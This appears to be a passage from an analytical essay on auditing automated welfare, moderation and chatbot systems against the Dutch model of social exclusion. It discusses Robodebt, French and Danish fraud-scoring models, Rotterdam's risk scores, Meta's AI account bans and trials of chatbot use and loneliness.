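The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of about A$1,970 each. These totals come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved a first settlement. The department took some of the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and also used private debt collectors.

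The government had no legal basis for using averaging to demand money from these 433,000 people, but some of them did owe money. When the department recalculated some of the debts without averaging, it found that the person owed as much as it had recovered, or more, so the number who owed nothing is smaller than 433,000.

A fairness metric might not have revealed the problem, because the software treated everyone's earnings the same way. If men and women had equally irregular earnings, for example, their error rates would have been similar. Checking a few hundred debts against people's payslips would have exposed the errors.

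#### What people went without

RNZ (2023), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reports that people took out loans, sold their cars or used up their savings to pay debts due within weeks. According to Community Legal Centres Australia, others felt pressure to withdraw retirement savings early. The New Daily's *robodebt victims told borrow to pay* (2022) describes a young woman with a A$12,000 debt who took her records to a Centrelink office. Staff said they could not help and suggested she borrow, so she went to a payday lender. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food and some died by suicide.

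When someone borrowed from a payday lender to repay Centrelink, the department's accounts showed the debt as repaid, but the household still owed the money, now to a lender that charged for the loan. An auditor who recorded only the sums recovered would treat the borrower the same as someone who had paid from savings, and would count a refund of the original sum as a full remedy for both. Auditors would do better to ask people where the money came from.

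The sums recovered also leave out the roughly 52,000 people who received a demand but paid nothing. Some may have lost money in other ways, for instance by taking unpaid time off work to look for old payslips.

These accounts from witnesses, lawyers and journalists establish that people went without necessities because of Robodebt, but not how many did. Surveying a random sample of the 433,000 about arrears, borrowing and missed meals could have given an estimate while the scheme was still running.

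#### The Royal Commission and the settlements

The government set up a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), under the former judge Catherine Holmes. Her report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Ministers also heard in February 2015 that they would need new legislation. The proposal to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

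One of the Commission's 57 recommendations would have dealt with the problem in the welfare office example. Under it, staff should not start or continue recovering a debt that is under review or in dispute unless the law expressly allows it. They should also consider each person's circumstances before starting recovery and respond to hardship. The Commission also recommended considering a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, covering their technical aspects and their impact on fairness, bias and "client usability". Material deprivation is not on that list, so such a body could fulfil its remit without checking whether people had paid their rent.

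Under the first settlement, the government paid about A$112 million in addition to refunding the debts. That is less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had lost money. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, saw little evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he suspected a "massive" blunder. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two of the claimants used them to challenge the settlement, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about whether it was.

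In 2025 the government agreed to a second settlement worth up to A$548.5 million, which Justice Beach approved in June 2026. His reasons, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026), set out who can claim and for what. The settlement includes A$475 million in compensation. The judge awarded A$35 million of this to the company that helped finance the case, which leaves an average of roughly A$3,500 for each of the about 125,000 people who registered. In August the company went to the appeals court over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

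The terms of the second settlement come close to the distinction between money taken and deprivation:

- People from whom the government recovered money can take a fixed A$1,750 without giving evidence of any further loss.
- Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them.
- Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment of losses beyond the refunded debt, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness.

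The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to that death.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028. Someone who took out a loan in 2016 to pay a Robodebt could therefore wait 12 years to be compensated for the interest. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had expected.

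### When poverty raises the score

Robodebt pushed people into hardship, and the French family benefits agency, CNAF, has used signs of hardship to decide whom to investigate. For more than a decade, CNAF has run a machine learning model that gives each household a risk score. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained the code of older versions and published an analysis in 2023. It found that having a low income, being unemployed, receiving the minimum income benefit, spending a large part of income on rent and living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood all raised a household's score. The European AI & Society Fund lists disability and single motherhood as further factors.

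The Fund writes that the model flagged 13 million households as high-risk, but this is almost certainly the number it scored. In the same passage, the Fund writes that the agency ranks nearly half of the French population each year, and 13 million households contain about that many people. If all of them were high-risk, the score would not help the agency choose whom to investigate.

In the Dutch model's terms, most of these characteristics are risk factors for exclusion. Using them to select people increases deprivation even if the overall number of errors stays the same. Suppose half of all honest claimants are poor, and 70% of the poor lack the savings to survive an interruption in payments, compared with 10% of the others. A model that wrongly flags 10% of both halves puts 4% of honest claimants into arrears:

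0.5 × 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.04

Another model relies on signs of poverty, so it wrongly flags 15% of the poor and 5% of the others. Its overall false positive rate is still 10%, but it puts 5.5% into arrears:

0.5 × 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.055

An auditor who compared men with women, or citizens with foreigners, might not notice any difference between these models. Comparing error rates by income would reveal it, but bias tests seldom cover income. Amsterdam's tests, for example, focused on nationality and gender.

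There is a reasonable argument for using such information. People on low incomes often depend on means-tested benefits, which require frequent declarations, and they can make a mistake in each one. A model trained to find wrong payments will therefore tend to select these people. This might even help them if the agency only telephoned to correct a form, since an early correction prevents a large debt. But the Fund, drawing on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, describes investigators who counted toothbrushes in people's homes and questioned their neighbours, and says that hundreds of thousands of people had their benefits automatically cancelled. Given these consequences, the agency should at least keep paying people until it has checked their case.

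In October 2024 a coalition of 15 organisations led by La Quadrature du Net and including Amnesty International asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. It is unclear whether the court has ruled. The Fund also describes a Spanish case about BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with energy bills. BOSCO had refused some people who were entitled to help, and in 2025 Spain's Supreme Court upheld the right of the journalism group Civio to see its source code. An auditor with that code can work out why BOSCO refused a household, but has to ask the household whether it could still afford to heat its home.

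## Social participation

In the SCP model, social participation covers contact with other people, social networks and involvement in social life. A family that cannot afford to heat its living room counts as materially deprived, and its social participation may also fall short if it stops inviting people round. Software can reduce this contact by shutting people out of the places where they meet, by working badly for them, or by giving them less reason to turn to each other.

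### What the survey questions measure

Five of the six participation items in the 17-item index, such as missing the company of others and having people to lean on, come from a loneliness scale that De Jong Gierveld and Kamphuis published in 1985. Only the sixth measures contact itself, with neighbours and people in the street, and it has the largest weight, 0.36 out of a total of 1.16.

The scale has no item on how often people see friends or whether they belong to a club. Van Bergen and colleagues count the items on club memberships and visits as material deprivation, because those items measure only whether people can afford these activities. The SCP's 15-item index has a similar emphasis, with four participation items about feeling cut off, having good conversations, being understood and having contact with neighbours.

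This makes the scale awkward for auditing online services. If a platform closes the account a man uses to talk to relatives abroad, he may report feeling lonelier, but his answer about the neighbours will stay the same, or improve if he goes out more. The five loneliness items also cannot distinguish someone who has lost friends from someone who has the same friends but enjoys their company less.

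### Paid work and a say in AI

Some researchers count paid work as participation. Burchardt, Le Grand and Piachaud (2002), in *Degrees of Exclusion*, call a person socially excluded if they do not take part in the key activities of their society. They count four such activities in Britain: consumption, production, political engagement and social interaction. Someone without a job could therefore be excluded on production alone. In the Dutch model, unemployment is only a risk factor, so an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects loses social participation only if their contact with others also falls.

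In writing about AI, "participation" often means having a say in how to design or govern a system. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "Right to AI", under which people affected by AI systems could help decide the systems' aims, how they use data and which risks are acceptable. They build on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 eight-rung ladder of citizen participation. On the lowest rung, manipulation, officials only pretend to involve people. Informing and consulting are in the middle, and on the top rung citizens are in control.

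Mushkani and colleagues reduce the ladder to four tiers. On the lowest, people are consumers who can at most fill in a feedback form. On the second, companies take some user feedback into account. On the third, governments set rules and hold consultations. On the highest, citizens govern systems themselves, for example through assemblies and jointly owned data. The order of the middle tiers is debatable, since a company that commits to following its users' votes gives them more say than a government that sets rules without consulting anyone.

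The SCP's social participation dimension is about having company, which is separate from having a say. A lonely person can sit on a council that oversees an algorithm, and someone with many friends may have no influence over any of the software they use. An auditor who reports that a city "ensured participation" because it held three workshops has therefore not assessed this dimension.

### Systems that refuse entry

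Australia bars children under 16 from holding accounts on a number of social media platforms. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports results from the country's online safety regulator for 803 children aged 10 to 15. In March and April 2026, 42.1% had an account on at least one restricted platform, down from 52.4% in late 2025. But 81.5% had used such a platform in the previous four weeks, so at least 39% had done so without an account. The number of closed accounts would therefore greatly overstate how many children had lost all access. It is less clear how much contact with other people they kept, since children without accounts may watch videos without talking to anyone.

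*Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a test by people who had helped design the age-check regime. They opened 50 accounts, giving their age as 16, and nine out of ten platforms never asked for proof. Platforms that check nobody at sign-up cannot wrongly turn away adults at that point. Stricter checks would keep out more children, but probably also more people over 16 who look young or have no identity document.

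A fairness metric would count only that last group as errors. When a platform correctly refuses a 14-year-old, the metric records a success, although the child may lose touch with friends. An auditor of social participation should count that loss and leave parliament to decide whether the protection is worth it.

Account suspensions affect people who already have contacts on a service. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that AI would decide more cases, and later laid off thousands of employees, including people who had done this work. *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times investigation, reports these changes and describes the case of Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband from Portugal and has nearly a million followers. Meta marked their accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. It rejected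 her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. Users who appeal an AI decision often find that another AI handles the appeal (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*).

The Hansons used their accounts mainly for business. The case of Jasmine Ault from Toronto is closer to what the SCP means by participation. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* that Meta permanently closed Ault's Facebook and Instagram accounts without warning. She lost 20 years of memories and could reach only chatbots when she tried to get them back.

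Meta's spokesman told the New York Times that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and find 10% more violations. He added that older tools had closed the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Even if the 13% figure is right, Meta may not be locking out fewer people. If the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes per decision but make twice as many decisions, total mistakes rise by 74% (2 × 0.87 = 1.74).

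In June, the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a permanent account closure for the first time. It upheld the closure because the account holder had made severe threats against a journalist, but had wider concerns about due process. According to the Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, more than 750 people and organisations submitted comments. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes the Board's summary of these comments, which said that many users could not appeal, never received an explanation or could not download their own content. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments help identify problems but cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

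It is hard to tell which users Meta's suspensions harm most. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that they often affect queer and progressive accounts, and that critics accuse the company of censorship. A fairness metric could show whether Meta wrongly suspends these accounts more often than others, but only Meta has the full list of suspensions needed to calculate it.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a classification of AI harms based on social media posts, lists wrongful account bans separately from the lack of a human to appeal to. This distinction helps auditors because a platform could halve its wrongful bans and still leave the users it wrongly bans with nobody to talk to. Another platform might wrongly ban many users but reverse each ban within an hour, which would hardly affect anyone's social life.

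### Systems that work worse for some people

Speech recognition can let somebody in and still serve them badly. Engineers usually measure its mistakes with the word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a correct one and count the words it replaced (S), left out (D) or added (I), then divide by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

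The best-known comparison between groups of speakers is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues. They ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the systems made 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are out of date. An auditor should test the current version of a product, using recordings of the people who depend on it.

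The rate also weights every word equally. If someone dictates "I can't come on Friday" and the software writes "I can come on Friday", it has made one error in five words, a rate of 20%. If it writes "I can't come on a Friday", the rate is also 20%, but only the first error would lead a friend to expect the speaker on Friday.

Many smaller languages have no test that auditors could use to calculate an error rate. Mushkani and colleagues describe a project in which speakers of African languages worked with researchers to create translation data and benchmarks for more than 30 of those languages. Where no benchmark exists, the lack of a reported gap may only mean that nobody has tested for one, much as a lender's figures can leave out applicants without a credit file.

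Disabled people's experience shows why a low error rate is not enough either. *The Three Praxes Framework* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) reviews 90 papers on "social accessibility", an idea that Kristen Shinohara and Jacob Wobbrock introduced in 2011 so that assistive technology would not be judged on function alone. On this view, access depends partly on other people. A deaf woman whose captioning app makes few mistakes may still miss most of a dinner conversation if her friends all talk at once. A man whose speech the software often gets wrong may manage well because his brother repeats things for him.

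Jang and colleagues also find that researchers who build tools largely work apart from those who study relationships. This helps explain why the same people seldom measure both errors and friendships. A high error rate is good evidence that a tool creates a barrier for someone, but weak evidence that they have lost contact with anybody, because they may type, telephone or ask for help instead.

### Chatbots and contact with other people

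A chatbot can work perfectly for everyone and still change how much people see each other. In an early week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely right after each daily session with a chatbot. But people who feel better after a chat may still see fewer friends, and a week is too short to show long-term effects.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness with eight questions on a scale from 1 to 4, and contact with family, friends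 and others on a scale from 0 to 5. At the start, the average scores were 2.22 for loneliness and 3.23 for contact.

After four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues accept that holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, but they chose how long to use it, and people who are becoming lonelier may talk to it more. Random assignment supports firmer conclusions about the chatbot's design. Users of either voice were a little less lonely than users of text, and people who discussed personal topics were a little lonelier than those who could choose any topic. These differences were tiny, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.04.

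*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot every day with people who played word games, and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. The trial had 183 participants and lasted 21 days, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). With about 90 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it cannot rule out a small effect.

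In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's inner workings to make it warmer or colder. They had 2,028 British adults, enough to look for small effects, talk to one of the versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Warmer versions made no discernible difference to a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (an estimated 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin from −0.02 to 0.10). This is fairly strong evidence that a month with a warmer chatbot does about as much for people's social lives as a month with a colder one. It does not show how either compares with using no chatbot.

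A chatbot's habit of agreeing may matter more than its warmth. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters with a chatbot that supported their views, and others with a neutral one. Users of the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, but they spent just as much time with other people. The SCP's scale could show this as a loss of participation even though nobody had lost any contact.

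#### Giving up AI for two weeks

The most direct test is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. They used a browser extension to block the websites and checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

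Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also reported more social support (0.10) and more frequent contact in person (0.18). Time spent socialising rose too, and the difference between the groups widened over the two weeks, but the overall difference could have been due to chance. Working time did not change noticeably. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely.

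Participants' explanations suggest how this might work. About 8% of the 14-day group's comments mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues. Another 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. Still, 42% of comments described little or no change in social contact.

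One reason for caution is that participants knew which group they were in and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Those in the 14-day group also earned an $80 bonus for staying off AI, compared with less than $6 for the others. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out, compared with 14% in the 14-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the dropouts, but no adjustment can fully make up for missing people. The trial also included only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so those who depend most on it probably didn't take part.

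An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small for one person but could matter in a large population. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve and a fixed cut-off marks the loneliest 5%. If everyone's score fell by 0.10 standard deviations, about 4% would remain above it, a fifth fewer people. Nobody knows whether the effect would be the same for the loneliest people, who matter most in an audit of exclusion.

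### Staying away by choice

Some people may see few others because they prefer it. Burchardt and colleagues regard this as the largest gap between the idea of social exclusion and its measurement, because the idea concerns the opportunity to take part, but surveys record whether people do. The Dutch loneliness items partly solve the problem, since people who are content alone will not report missing company. Such people still score badly on the item about neighbours.

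Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media spent more time on offline social activities and felt better. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an account suspension leaves someone with fewer contacts. But the people in those experiments had agreed to stop and knew when they could return, while someone in Ault's position had no time to save her photographs or tell friends where else to find her.

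With chatbots, a person's choice may result from using the system. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, often because they felt it understood them best. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had used a warmer chatbot were about 6 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to seek AI companionship in future. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) also found that AI emotional support shifts people's preferences even when they have not chosen it.

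Asking users whether they withdrew voluntarily would therefore not be enough. It would help to ask about AI and people separately, as the researchers did in that last trial, because someone can start confiding in a chatbot and still confide in friends as much as before. When a platform restores a suspended account, the auditor can also check whether the person comes back. If not, the auditor should ask why, since the person may be happier without the account or afraid of losing everything again.

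### What an auditor can measure

Some consequences for participation leave a record, and users can report others fairly reliably.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time locked out | Platform records, from suspension to restored access, with unresolved cases included | Whether the person missed anyone |
| Alternatives available | Asking suspended users which of their contacts and groups they can still reach | Contacts they would have made later |
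| Abandoned attempts | The share of calls, messages or sign-ups that people give up after an error | Whether they succeeded another way |
| Change in contact | The same questions before and after, with online and in-person contact kept apart | What caused the change, unless there is a comparison group |

Alternatives to a platform probably deserve the most attention, because they determine how much a lockout matters. A week without Instagram matters much less to someone who has all their friends' phone numbers than to someone new to a town where the parents' group, the football team and the tenants' association arrange everything on Instagram.

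Change in contact is the measure closest to the SCP's definition, but also the most expensive. To detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations with a single survey, an auditor would need nearly 1,600 people in each of two groups. Surveying the same people before and after would reduce this to about 560 per group if their two scores correlated at 0.8. But nobody knows in advance whom a platform will wrongly suspend, so the auditor would have to survey very many users first or rely on people's memories of how often they used to see their friends.

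Calculating lost friendships from an error rate would be guesswork. Suppose an auditor assumes that 30% of the people a speech system serves badly stop using it, that 20% of those lose a friend as a result, and that half of those do not find another. The estimate is then 3% of the people served badly (0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50). If each assumption could be half or double the true figure, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 24%. Clubs that people never joined and friends they never met are even harder to count, because neither the platform nor the person has a record of them.

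## Normative integration

Normative integration is the dimension that concerns conduct. Someone with friends, enough money and a good doctor can still fall short on it. Van Bergen and colleagues describe a shortfall as non-compliance with the core values of society. They report that participants in the SCP's focus groups gave everyday examples such as disrespect for others, taking change from a cashier without saying thank you, and leaving rubbish out on the wrong day.

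### The four survey items

The 17-item index measures this dimension with four statements. The loading shows how closely the answers to each one follow the common exclusion score.

| Statement | Loading | Another possible reason for an unfavourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| I give to good causes | 0.40 | No money to spare |
| I sometimes do something for my neighbours | 0.41 | Illness, or neighbours who never ask |
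| I put glass items in the bottle bank | 0.31 | Trouble walking or carrying |
| Work is just a way of earning money | 0.36 | A dull or badly paid job |

The bottle bank item only just clears the usual minimum loading of 0.30. None of the statements is about breaking the law. An honest claimant and one who has cheated the welfare office for years could give identical answers, so an auditor cannot use the scale to check whether a fraud model picked the right people. The four items are also too loosely related to give a reliable score for one person.

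The reason for including conduct goes back to Durkheim, who worried about what happens to people when shared norms weaken. On this view, a person may have an income and company and still stand outside society because its expectations no longer mean anything to them. The other three dimensions would not show this. But Durkheim's anomie describes a whole community, whereas the survey looks for individuals who depart from norms that most people still follow. If a man throws his bottles in the bin while his neighbours recycle theirs, that is poor evidence that the community's norms have weakened.

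### Conduct and blame

Ruth Levitas makes the main objection in *The concept and measurement of social exclusion*. She distinguishes three ways of talking about exclusion in British and European politics. In one, excluded people lack money and services, and in another they lack paid work. In the third, which she calls the "moral underclass" discourse, their own behaviour or morals are the problem. She finds much of this discourse around the reports of the Social Exclusion Unit, which the British government set up in 1997. She argues that the unit's early reports on truancy and teenage pregnancy dwelt on old stereotypes of idle young men and sexually irresponsible young women.

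Levitas warns that indicators can stigmatise people by defining their behaviour or situation as exclusion. Her example is the number of households without paid work, which reflects the moral value that governments place on having a job and ignores necessary unpaid work, such as caring for relatives. The Dutch item on work is open to a stronger version of this criticism, because it counts a full-time cleaner as closer to exclusion for saying that the job is just a way of earning money.

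A defender of the Dutch model can reply that the dimension describes how far people are from the dominant norms of their society and does not blame them for it. The index partly supports this. It does not record motives. A rich man who gives nothing to charity and never recycles also scores badly, although he is not socially excluded if he has no other shortfall. Van Bergen and colleagues also chose graded categories partly to avoid the stigma of labelling particular groups.

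The reply is less convincing when the score changes because of something another party did. Take a woman who gives to charity, helps her neighbours, recycles her bottles and sees more in work than money. With the invented values used earlier for material deprivation (2 for an answer that indicates a problem and −0.3 for one that does not), her score is

−0.3 × (0.28 + 0.32 + 0.21 + 0.29) = −0.33

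A welfare office then wrongly stops her benefit, and she can no longer afford to give to charity:

2 × 0.28 − 0.3 × (0.32 + 0.21 + 0.29) = 0.31

Her values have not changed, but the survey records a decline in her normative integration. The scale does not imply that she is to blame, but anyone who reads "lack of normative integration" in a table will probably look for the cause in her. The SCP's wider list of signs makes this more likely because it includes delinquency and misuse of social security, which people ordinarily consider blameworthy.

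Levitas accepts that nobody can measure exclusion without some idea of an acceptable way to live. She asks researchers to state their normative judgements openly and to examine them. The Dutch researchers do the first by publishing the items and explaining that they came from focus groups. That is a reasonable response for an anonymous survey of the whole population, but it would not protect a claimant whose score reached the office that decides on her benefit.

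### Should an auditor measure compliance?

In an audit, normative integration could refer to whether people comply with norms, whether a system penalises lawful but unusual ways of living, or whether wrongful treatment makes people withdraw their trust and cooperation. Only compliance matches the SCP's definition.

Two arguments support measuring normative integration. An auditor who leaves out its four items cannot calculate the 17-item index, because the index's weights and cut-off depend on all four dimensions. Wrongful treatment may also change how people behave. For example, a father whose benefit is wrongly stopped might take undeclared work to pay the rent, and an auditor who never asks about conduct would miss this.

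The case against is stronger. The auditor would be scoring citizens for conformity when a public body may already suspect them of fraud. The audited organisation could also misuse the result. If the people its model flagged give less to charity, it might present this as a sign that the model found the right people, even though stopping their money caused the difference.

A sensible compromise is to ask the four questions only in an anonymous survey and use the answers only to calculate the overall index. The auditor should not publish compliance scores for the people a system flagged, or for ethnic groups among them. Recalculating the index without these questions would show whether the audit's conclusion depends on them.

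### Unusual households in Denmark

Software can treat a lawful but unusual way of living as suspicious. Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, is the clearest example. The government set it up in 2012 to take over payments from the municipalities, and a company called ATP administers the benefits for it. A joint data unit combines public registers on millions of residents, and models use the data to list people to investigate. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) draws on documents about four of these models and on interviews with officials, claimants and advocates.

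Some Danish pensions and child benefits include extra money for single people, so the agency has a legitimate reason to check who is single. A model called "Really Single" helps choose which claimants to check. It repeatedly splits the data and picks out claimants who look very different from the rest. Amnesty International calls this approach "supervised" in one place and "unsupervised" in another. A supervised model learns from past cases of fraud, while an unsupervised one learns only what is unusual.

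Random splitting isolates unusual households in fewer cuts. Suppose 99 two-room flats have between one and three residents, and one flat has nine. The software makes a cut at a random point between one and nine. The cut has a (9 − 3) / (9 − 1), or 75%, chance of falling between three and nine, which isolates the family of nine. Isolating one of the other households takes many more cuts. The software therefore treats the large family as an outlier without using any information about fraud.

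The agency blacked out the details of its own calculation, but scores for housing and for "atypical" residents strongly influenced the model's results. Amnesty International expects the model to pick out people who live alone in a large home and large families in small ones. Another input is used to find people whose reported income looks too low to live on. Officials said that the registers contained mistakes, especially the one on buildings, which owners do not always update. A family could therefore look overcrowded if nobody had recorded an extension to its home.

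#### Who lives in an unusual household

A 2022 study cited by Amnesty International found that 3% of older people from the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 14% of Arab elders, 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. Suppose a model flags 10% of honest claimants in extended families and 1% of the others. It will then flag

- 0.03 × 10% + 0.97 × 1% = 1.3% of the majority group, and
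- 0.41 × 10% + 0.59 × 1% = 4.7% of the Pakistani group.

The second figure is more than three and a half times the first, although the model has no information on ethnicity. *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026), a statement by Denmark's Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd), makes the same general point about algorithms that have no data on a person's ethnicity, sex or age.

A large household is also weak evidence of cohabitation as the agency defines it. Its guidelines define cohabiting people as those who share a household with someone they could legally marry and who gain the financial and practical advantages of a couple. A widow who lives with her son and grandchildren is not cohabiting with them in this sense, but the model may still count her household as large. The guidelines make the definition less clear by adding that people can count as cohabiting without being in a relationship.

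Claimants may find it hard to prove that they are single. An official of DaneAge, an organisation for older people, told Amnesty International that the agency had asked pensioners how much time they spent with someone and whether they ate together every day. She suggested that the pensioners could use their electricity or water consumption as evidence. A man whose disabled wife had moved to a nursing home had the opposite problem. His municipality wrote that the couple should change their status to "separated", and he had to sign a letter confirming that they were still married after 46 years. It is unclear whether a model had selected any of these people. Officials can enforce a narrow idea of the family without software, so an auditor should find out whether a person or software started each case.

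#### The case for the agency

Some unusual living arrangements do warrant checking. One official mentioned 20 adults registered in a two-room flat, and it is reasonable to doubt that all of them live there. Being an outlier also does harm only through its consequences, such as having to produce a lease and bank statements, or losing a payment.

In 2023, 54% of the "Really Single" cases that the control unit opened were legitimate. Amnesty International concludes that the agency must ensure that no false positives occur, but no method of selecting cases, human or automated, can achieve that. The 54% figure does not show what share of all honest claimants the agency investigated, or whether large families were over-represented among them.

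An auditor could compare false positive rates between types of household. This is an ordinary fairness metric, so the normative dimension adds no new calculation, but it suggests a comparison that tests by sex and nationality leave out. The auditor needs the results of the investigations and a random sample of claimants the model did not flag. The agency refused to give Amnesty International the data for bias tests.

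The auditor should also ask which eligibility condition each input helps to check. Marital status is obviously relevant to a supplement for single people, while the number of rooms is much less relevant. These findings describe the system and should not be included in anyone's exclusion score.

#### Ties abroad

A second Danish model, "Model Abroad", is used to find people who may have left the country while still receiving benefits. It scores the strength of a person's ties with each country relative to other recipients, with citizenship as one input. The agency prioritizes people with medium or strong ties outside the European Economic Area. It replied to Amnesty International that citizenship has a low weight and that the model selects only people who also have weak or no ties to Denmark.

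That is a safeguard for a foreign citizen with a job and children in Denmark. But a low weight can still decide a borderline case, so the agency could treat two people with otherwise identical lives differently because of their citizenship. Amnesty International calls this direct discrimination. Without the data, nobody outside the agency can tell how many cases citizenship decides.

The agency has resisted other requests for information too. In 2023 it told the Danish data protection authority about six control tools that used AI, and a journalist then asked for the documents behind that answer. According to a ruling by the Danish parliament's ombudsman (Folketingets Ombudsmand), *Myndigheder kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger* (2025), the agency withheld some of the facts in its impact assessment, arguing that they were wrong and therefore irrelevant. It had also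 inserted the word "can" into several headings before releasing them. The ombudsman replied that the agency had partly based its risk assessment on these facts, so the public had a legitimate interest in checking them, and asked the agency to reopen the case. Auditors often start with an impact assessment, and here the agency itself believed that the final version contained errors.

### Rotterdam's risk scores

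Rotterdam's model flagged people who resembled those the city had investigated before, whereas the Danish household model flags people who are unlike other claimants. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published an investigation of the Rotterdam model in March 2023. According to the European AI & Society Fund's summary of their findings, the inputs included gender, age, relationship status and whether someone had children. The model put women, parents, migrants and people who did not speak Dutch at a disadvantage, and disproportionately flagged young single mothers with poor Dutch.

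It is lawful to be a single mother or to speak poor Dutch. Either may make mistakes on a form more likely, which could justify an offer of help. In Rotterdam, however, families whom the city wrongly accused had their benefits paused. Amsterdam's designers later left gender, nationality and age out of Smart Check, but this did not prevent bias.

The Rotterdam model also used caseworkers' subjective notes as inputs. Notes can be useful, for instance when they record that a claimant has trouble reading. But suppose an official writes that a woman was untidy and evasive, when she had come straight from a night shift and did not understand the questions. The model converts that impression into a number, which may raise her risk score, and the next official sees the score without the circumstances. If officials are more suspicious of people whose manners differ from their own, the scores will partly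 reflect the norms of the office.

Comparing error rates by gender or language could reveal the effect on those groups, but it would not explain why the errors occurred, and it might miss people who made a bad impression for some other reason. An auditor could have two caseworkers assess the same interviews independently and see how often they agree. If they often disagree, what the model learns depends partly on which caseworker was on duty.

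Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that advises public bodies, responded to the Rotterdam case with a guide that sets strict conditions for such models. The Dutch ministry responsible for digitalisation accepted the guide, and any of the country's 342 municipalities can use it.

### Trust after a wrongful accusation

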